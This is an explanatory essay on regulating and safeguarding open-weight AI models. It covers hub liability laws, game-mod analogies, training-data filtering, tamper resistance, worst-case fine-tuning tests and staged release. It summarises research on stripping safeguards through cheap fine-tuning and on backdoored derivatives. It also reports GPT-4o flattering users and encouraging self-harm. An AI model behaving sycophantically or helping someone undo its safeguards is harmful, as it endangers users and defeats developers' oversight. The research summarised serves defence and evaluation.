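Under the Digital Services Act, a host in the EU is not liable for illegal material its users store until it knows about the material. It must then act quickly or risk losing this protection. It must also give people a way to report illegal content, and must normally tell uploaders why it removed or restricted something. Most hosts above a certain size must also let uploaders challenge a decision. Governments can't require a host to monitor everything its users upload, but a host may search voluntarily without losing its protection.

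The Act doesn't define which models are illegal. It relies on other EU and national laws, so anyone complaining about a model has to cite one of them. The nudification ban may help, because someone could tell Hugging Face that a particular Space breaks it, and the company would then struggle to argue that it knew of nothing illegal. Complaints about adapters will remain uncertain until a court or regulator decides whether the ban covers adapters.

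Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks of their services. Hugging Face has 18 million registered users worldwide, but the law also counts visitors without accounts, so that figure alone doesn't show whether it meets the threshold. Smaller hubs must respond to complaints but don't have to search for problems.

British law has changed how the mod hub Nexus Mods sorts its files. The site revised its adult tags to cover categories such as pornography, suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and body stigma. These closely match the kinds of content that the UK regulator expects sites to protect children from under the Online Safety Act. Once staff add one of these tags, it is locked in place. The site also reports to the National Crime Agency users who upload the most serious illegal material.

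Laws can lead hosts to remove too much, just as payment companies can. After a British ban on certain pornography, sites deleted material that its makers did not believe was illegal. Cole (2026), in *UK Sex Workers Wake Up to Sites Purging Their Content*, reported that the makers got little explanation. A host that could be punished for keeping an illegal file, but not for deleting a legal one, will usually delete files it is unsure about. The European duty to give reasons lets an uploader dispute something specific, though it doesn't remove the host's incentive to delete.

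### A tool offence in Britain and a picture offence in the United States

In its 2025 Crime and Policing Bill, the UK government introduced an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone has used the tool to make an image. The definition of a tool is broad enough to include electronic information such as model weights.

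The most unusual part of the offence is that it covers possession. Deleting a model from a hub normally leaves downloaded copies untouched, but under this offence a person who keeps a copy can also be guilty. A hub that knows what such a file is for and continues to supply it could be at risk too. The words "made or adapted" should exclude a general image model that somebody misuses. They are harder to apply to a merge of several pornographic models that happens to produce images of children more readily than any of the original models did.

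The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed into law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures or videos of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required sites that host users' content to remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty.

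The Act applies to a nude sample picture of a real person on a model's page, but it doesn't require the hub to remove the model that made the picture. The uploader can replace the sample with a clothed portrait and keep offering the same model.

The table shows how far each of these laws goes.

| Law | The file | Its maker | Its host | The output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on model providers | Requires documentation, not removal | Only after a very large modification | No | Only under separate labelling rules |
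| EU nudification ban | Probably only as part of a working system | Yes, if the purpose is forbidden or safeguards are inadequate | If the host itself provides the system | If a professional user makes it deliberately |
| EU Digital Services Act | If another law makes it illegal | Only by losing the upload or account | Yes, once it knows | If another law makes it illegal |
| UK offence on child abuse image tools | Yes, including private copies | Yes | If it knowingly supplies the file | Covered by older offences |
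| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | Only if they publish intimate images | Must remove reported images | Yes |

Suppose somebody in the EU uploads an adapter trained on twenty photographs of a woman who isn't a public figure, and its page shows only ordinary portraits. The uploader used far too little computing power to count as a provider of a general-purpose model. The nudification ban is a doubtful basis for a complaint, because the adapter is not a complete system and its page doesn't offer it for sexual use. The UK offence doesn't apply because the woman is an adult.

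Data protection law may be more useful to her, because the uploader used her photographs and published a file that reproduces her face. If she knew about the adapter, she could send the hub a notice on that basis. The American law would help only after somebody had published an intimate picture on a site it covers and she had found it. A hub's own rule against unauthorised likenesses could protect her earlier than any of these laws.

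### When a hub changes hands

The owners of a hub can change its rules without waiting for a law. Robin Scott, who founded Nexus Mods in 2001, announced in June 2025 that the company Chosen was taking it over. The new owner, Victor Folmann, chose compulsory AI labels over the ban that many users wanted. The previous owner might have done the same, but users had no vote on the takeover or the labels.

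A new owner can also side with creators. The new owners of ArtStation, a site where artists show their work, made protection against AI training the default setting after taking over in 2026. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, reported that they presented this as putting artists first. However, a setting can't physically stop a company from copying pictures that anyone can see.

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, announced in September 2026, is far larger. Huang promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. The announcement also mentioned improvements to safety and model evaluation but didn't describe any change to what the site forbids.

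Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models, so it profits when more people run them. It therefore has a reason to keep Hugging Face large and easy to use, and little commercial reason to take down a popular model whose safeguards have been removed. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models, and it will own the site that ranks them against its competitors' models. Users may reasonably want written rules for trending lists and removals.

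On the other hand, Nvidia has much more money than Hugging Face to review uploads, and more to lose from a scandal. It sells to governments and large companies that could complain about sexual deepfakes on its site. These customers could have more influence than the people depicted, who buy nothing from Nvidia. But the customers will probably care most about malware and security, and may never notice an adapter made to depict a private person.

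### Buyers who avoid a country's models

Large customers can also change which models people build on. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, the report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples and called the trend a security risk. The chairs recommended keeping these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. They warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years.

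The recommendations can influence companies that want government contracts, even though they are not law. Cursor's maker was already considering a move away from Chinese models. A purchasing rule of this kind applies to the deployer, and it should be easier to enforce than a rule for anonymous uploaders because the deployer has a known address and a contract to lose.

To apply such a rule, a buyer would have to decide whether a derivative counts as Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and people all over the world fine-tune and merge them. An American company may publish a fine-tune of Qwen under an American name, even though nearly all the original weights have barely changed. If the rule covers only models that Chinese companies publish, a supplier could avoid it by republishing one under another name. If it covers every descendant, buyers will need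 reliable lineage records or tests.

A model's country of origin is also only a rough guide to its security. A Chinese company could in principle put a backdoor in a base model, and buyers can avoid that risk by avoiding all Chinese models. But an unknown uploader anywhere can add a backdoor to a derivative of an American model. A federal contractor that replaces Qwen with an unsigned, third-party copy of Llama would satisfy the rule but might be no safer.

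## What game publishers and model developers can build in

Hub rules, licences and laws work only if people obey them or somebody catches those who don't. The maker of the original game or model can also design it so that some alterations are difficult or useless. Game publishers have done this for decades and can keep adjusting the design after players have bought the game, but developers of open-weight models have to do almost all of it before release.

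### Limits that publishers put into games

A publisher can restrict what a mod's code can do. *World of Warcraft* add-ons are scripts that run inside the game and can use only the functions that the game's developer, Blizzard, provides. An add-on can rearrange the screen or show a timer, but it can't open the player's files, contact a server or cast a spell by itself. Malware like fractureiser, which relied on unrestricted mod code, would need a flaw in the game to spread through add-ons. Blizzard can also tighten the limits for everyone at once. In 2026 it stopped add-ons from acting on much of the live information about a fight, because some had started making decisions for players. Players who had used such add-ons only to follow the action lost them too.

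Official mod tools influence how people make mods but don't dictate it. Bethesda gives away the Creation Kit, an editor for its role-playing games, and most modders use it because it is the easiest way to make a mod that works. But PC modders can go beyond its limits. Many *Skyrim* players install an unofficial script extender, which gives mods abilities that Bethesda never offered.

Consoles are much stricter, because a player can normally install only what the console's maker allows. When Bethesda brought mods to the console versions of *Fallout 4* in 2016, players had to get them from a catalogue inside the game. On the PlayStation 4, mods could use only the pictures, sounds and models that the game already contained. This kept out imported nude images, along with new armour and new voice acting. If Bethesda removes a mod from the catalogue, players can't get it from another site on that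 console, so displacement is close to zero unless the player also owns a PC.

In online games, the server or an anti-cheat program on the player's machine compares the game's files with the expected ones and refuses the connection if they differ. Players can still alter their own copies for offline use, and determined cheaters try to hide their changes, but the check works fairly well because players must pass it to play online. It can also shut out players who aren't cheating. When Rockstar added an anti-cheat program to *Grand Theft Auto Online* in September 2024, Linux players, including those using Valve's Steam Deck, lost access.

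### How Rockstar absorbed FiveM

FiveM is a mod that lets people run their own multiplayer servers for *Grand Theft Auto V*. On many of these servers, players role-play as police officers, shopkeepers or criminals. In 2015 Rockstar suspended the game accounts of FiveM's developers and called the mod an unauthorised service whose code helped piracy. In 2017 Rockstar's parent company made its legal demand over OpenIV.

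Role-play servers then became popular with players and live-stream viewers, and everyone who joined one needed a copy of the game. In November 2022 Rockstar published rules that tolerated these servers but prohibited, for example, selling loot boxes and using other companies' characters or brands. In August 2023 it bought Cfx.re, the team behind FiveM.

The purchase gave Rockstar more precise control than a legal threat could. Every FiveM server needs a key from the team, so Rockstar can cancel the key of one server that breaks its rules and leave the rest running. Modders now had a publisher that wanted their work to continue, but the FiveM team was no longer independent of that publisher. There seem to be no published figures on whether harassment or cheating fell afterwards.

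A model developer could also hire the people who make a popular fine-tune. It would gain their skills and perhaps their goodwill, but it could not shut off the fine-tune by cancelling keys, because a fine-tune runs without them.

### No server to lock

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that people used through its own service. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, OpenAI could not replace the copies people had already downloaded.

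Once a model is released, users can also disable safeguards that sit outside the weights. Stability AI published the image model Stable Diffusion 1.0 in 2022 with a program that blocked explicit pictures, and users who downloaded the model could switch that program off.

Developers can release a private model's weights later, but they can't recall weights that are already public. Before releasing the weights, they can change what the model learns, make it harder to retrain, and test it as an attacker would. They can also release it in stages or keep the weights private.

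### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in place, which is why safety-stripped models are so easy to make. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has less to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They used all the text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

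The filter had two stages. First, a program kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two words from a list. A small language model then separated the remaining documents that were really about the dangerous subject from those about ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the second stage and deleted every document with two or more listed words. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

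The result was hard to measure because someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right on the usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge, so a model can score well without knowing any biology. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran another version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

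O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not bring the missing knowledge back to the filtered models. Filtering should therefore also help honest fine-tuners, who can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

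The protection also failed when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer. The model used the passage about as well as an ordinary model would. An additional safeguard stopped this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. They also tried teaching the models false facts about the subject, but this often improved the models' test scores.

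### Suppressing a subject during training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further and trained models against the unwanted subject while they were learning everything else. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. An ordinary training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the model's errors on a piece of text. In simplified form,

W ← W − ηg

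where g, the gradient, is the direction in which the errors grow fastest and η is the size of the step. After every 50 such steps, the researchers took one step the other way on some of the medical documents they had filtered out:

W ← W + cηg_med

For most models c was 5, so each of these steps was five times as large as an ordinary one. The model thus got repeatedly worse at medicine while it improved at the rest. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as a model trained without a filter. "Unlearning" here is a method the researchers applied to the filtered model after training, and "word-level filtering" removes individual medical tokens instead of whole documents.

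| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Unlearning | Word-level filtering | Suppression during training | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20 times |

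The advantage grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging, but the largest model here is tiny by current standards. It also had about 20 tokens of training text for each weight, or 20.6 billion in all, so the 2.09 million tokens that undid the suppression were

2.09 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.01%

of its original training. Suppression had side effects too. The largest model became somewhat worse at biology questions, though its general language ability hardly changed.

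Other work also supports acting early. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 study of the word-level method, found that an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo filtering as to undo unlearning in models with 1.8 billion weights.

### What it costs to undo these protections

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put a price on the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The earlier team's four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two powerful GPUs, which is

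17 × 2 / 4 = 8.5 GPU-hours

for each run. Rounded up to ten hours at $5 an hour, one run costs about $50. Maiwald and colleagues treat that run as enough to restore the lost knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resisting, so the true cost may be higher. Maiwald and colleagues also filtered data on viruses out of models that work with proteins, and fine-tuning restored the lost performance for about $80 even in the largest.

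If suppression raised the $50 cost by the same factor of 20 as in the medical experiment, the attack would cost $1,000. The two studies measured different things, so this is only a rough guide, but a serious criminal group could afford either sum. An attacker also needs suitable text and some skill. Many people who would misuse a model have neither, so these may be larger obstacles than the cost.

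One capable person can undo the protection and upload the result, and everyone else then only has to download it. The difficulty of retraining a model therefore protects the public mainly while nobody has shared a retrained copy, or while hubs keep such copies hard to find.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can remove a model's knowledge of a whole technical field but does little to change general tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to comply. They leave open whether it suits computer security, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. *Position* (2026) also raises the political objection that the method that removes knowledge of weapons could equally remove knowledge that a government dislikes. That is a reason to make developers disclose what they filter, since outsiders can't easily detect gaps in a model's knowledge.

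### Testing a model as an attacker would

A normal safety test counts how often a model refuses harmful requests. When the weights are open, a determined user can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore states that a worst-case assessment has to examine the model after malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical skill and a budget of millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. It then trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology, where the model could use a web browser, and in computer security.

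On the biology tests, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one measure and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. In tests with an outside organisation, the altered model scored roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open model already available. OpenAI concluded that release would add only a little to what anyone could already do, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

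If anything, the comparison overstated the risk gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the other open models the same hostile training. But a developer that compares its model only with existing open models can justify almost any release. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 20 points above today's best open model, and each new release scores 4 points higher than the last. Each step is small, but the fifth release reaches the danger level. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by also using a fixed threshold. However, it still judged its own product, and a company that has already paid to develop a model has a reason to find it safe enough.

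The same study suggests that removing half the training material on a subject may not be enough to keep a model from learning it. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half. The researchers compared it with o4-mini, a similar model without that cut, and found no clear difference in biology ability.

### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight safety. The table puts them in plainer words.

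| Stage | What researchers don't yet know how to do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Predict which harms filtering can prevent; filter well across languages, media and very large collections; tell when a model will work out dangerous things from harmless text |
| Tamper-resistant training | Make unlearning last; change a model's beliefs without side effects; stop a model from using harmful information that a user supplies |
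| Tests | Agree on good benchmarks; choose which alterations a worst-case test must include; find the strongest attacks without trying everything; test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Keep outsiders from reconstructing the part of a model that the developer holds back; make such split models fast enough; find practical uses for hardware locks or encryption |
| Provenance | Make watermarks that survive alteration; trace descent across a whole hub; prove affordably how somebody trained a model |

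Independent testers have confirmed that methods developers apply after initial training can resist, at best, several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add that nobody knows whether tamper resistance can become a meaningful barrier, since even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded language model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported hostile fine-tuning tests, and no report mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may do more than they publish, but hubs and customers can't take unpublished work into account.

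### A few video models and most of the sexual content

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked at whether developers' choices matter in practice. They counted how often the names of ten popular families of open-weight video models turned up in searches. The searches covered ordinary and sexual forums on Reddit, and models on Civitai and on a site that archives its content. The table gives each family's share of the results.

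| Model family | Ordinary Reddit forums | Sexual Reddit forums | Ordinary models on Civitai and the archive | Sexual models on Civitai and the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 15.8% | 40.1% | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 8.7% | 6.0% | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| The others together | 51.6% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 14.4% |

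Three developers' models thus account for more than 85% of the sexual results in both places. Search results are a crude measure, and sexual content is not necessarily non-consensual. Popularity also explains part of the pattern, since Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai but also 91% of the ordinary ones. Still, the figures show that a handful of companies supply most of the tools, so their decisions matter.

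Alibaba had reported filtering inappropriate material from Wan's training data but had not said how strictly. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers for details and got one brief reply. None of the developers had reported testing a model's sexual capabilities after fine-tuning.

Kamachee and colleagues' best evidence that filtering training data works comes from still images. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on web pictures that included pornography, then removed adult content from the data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. On Civitai, the researchers found 37,075 sexual derivatives of the 1.x models and 186 of the 2.x models, a 199-fold difference.

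That number exaggerates the effect of the filter, because version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. The 1.x family had 0.49 sexual derivatives for each ordinary one, and the 2.x family had 0.20. The numbers of ordinary derivatives were therefore about

37,075 / 0.49 ≈ 75,700 and 186 / 0.20 = 930

which is already an 81-fold difference. Relative to ordinary use, sexual derivatives were about 2.5 times as common for the unfiltered models. The filter's real effect probably lies somewhere between 2.5 and 199, since some users said they had abandoned version 2 precisely because it couldn't make sexual images.

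This history also supports the argument that new safeguards come too late, because people who wanted sexual images kept using version 1, which Stability AI could not take back. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and answer it with evidence from online piracy. One study they cite found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though the pirated copies still existed. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who may be easier to deter than professional criminals. Old models also lose their appeal as better ones appear, so safeguards in the next generation of video models would still matter.

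### Staged release and withheld weights

In a staged release, a developer first offers the model through its own service, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. It might then let customers fine-tune the model there, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, did a short version of this. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners could use the model in August 2026, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company had delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. By late September, anyone could download them.

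In Anthropic's tests that month, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in separate simulated tests its safeguards failed between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026; Vonk, *Open weights, no brakes*, 2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits if people distrust open ones. But the security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

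Evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. In July, American and British government institutes had tested another open model, Kimi K3, on 41 exploit tasks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, while the best closed models without safeguards averaged 20. Anyone who used the July result to argue that open models posed little danger would have had to reconsider within about two months.

Withholding weights can give defenders more time. Anthropic gave only trusted partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the five months before GLM-5.3 matched much of what Mythos Preview could do. The delay helped only to the extent that somebody then fixed the vulnerabilities.

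Z.ai has since written a more cautious policy with the safety organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that open-weight developers should take extra precautions at lower levels of capability than closed developers do, because they can't intervene after release. The framework is voluntary, and Z.ai's next release will be better evidence of its effect than the text is.

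### Does restriction miss the target?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open weights would leave the main problem unsolved. Fine-tuning can also strip the safeguards from closed models if the company offers it as a service. Researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes also expects restrictions to drive people to foreign providers, smuggled hardware and informal copies, where nobody can watch what they do.

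The first point is true but proves less than Gomes wants, because a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples, close the customer's account and repair the weakness for everyone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts that closed models share the problem but argues that stripping safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. Irreversibility is the clearer difference, since the figures these two works cite don't show that public weights make it cheaper. The open-weight example cost up to $200, although the two examples involved different models and so aren't directly comparable.

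Gomes's evidence of displacement comes largely from American export controls on chips, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of them. The smuggling shows that determined buyers get around a ban. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a developer never publishes a model, because nobody can smuggle a copy unless somebody steals one first. In that case, displacement would mean people switching to another developer's open model.

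If a company withholds a model, how soon people who would misuse it can switch to another depends on how many developers can make a comparable one. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. Another developer may therefore publish the equal of a withheld language model within months, in which case withholding it only delays misuse. Far fewer developers make the video models that people widely use for sexual content, so one company's decision to withhold a video model could have a larger effect.

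Gomes would rather control the hardware, for instance with chips that let others verify what they have run. That might eventually help with large training runs or attacks that need a data centre. It would do little to stop someone making sexual images on a gaming PC bought years ago, and Gomes acknowledges that existing hardware is a difficulty. Keeping weights private isn't enough to prevent such images either. Kamachee and colleagues note that people used the image editor of Grok, a closed model, to make up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour because its owner had not restricted it enough.

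### What people would lose

Restriction also hurts people who don't misuse models. Tse and colleagues note that open weights let outside researchers check a developer's claims, hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of smaller languages adapt a model that its developer never tuned for them. Gomes adds that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with GPUs, so much of the world can't train a leading model and, without open weights, would depend on foreign companies for access. Open weights also help security teams, such as the Hugging Face investigators who used GLM-5.2 after the July break-in.

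Most of these benefits don't require the newest model as soon as it is finished. A hospital that summarises records or a team that translates into Yoruba can usually do well with a model from six months earlier. A delay sets them back, but much less than a permanent ban would. Defenders are the exception, because they need the strongest model at the same time as attackers do. Early access for selected partners can meet this need for large software companies, but it may leave out volunteers who maintain small open-source projects.

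The US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act if their abilities grew. Those abilities have since grown a great deal, at least in cybersecurity, which strengthens the case for holding back a few of the most capable models until defenders have had time to use them. This growth is no reason to restrict the thousands of small models that people adapt for ordinary work. For image and video models, it is more useful to demand that developers clean the training data before publishing anything.
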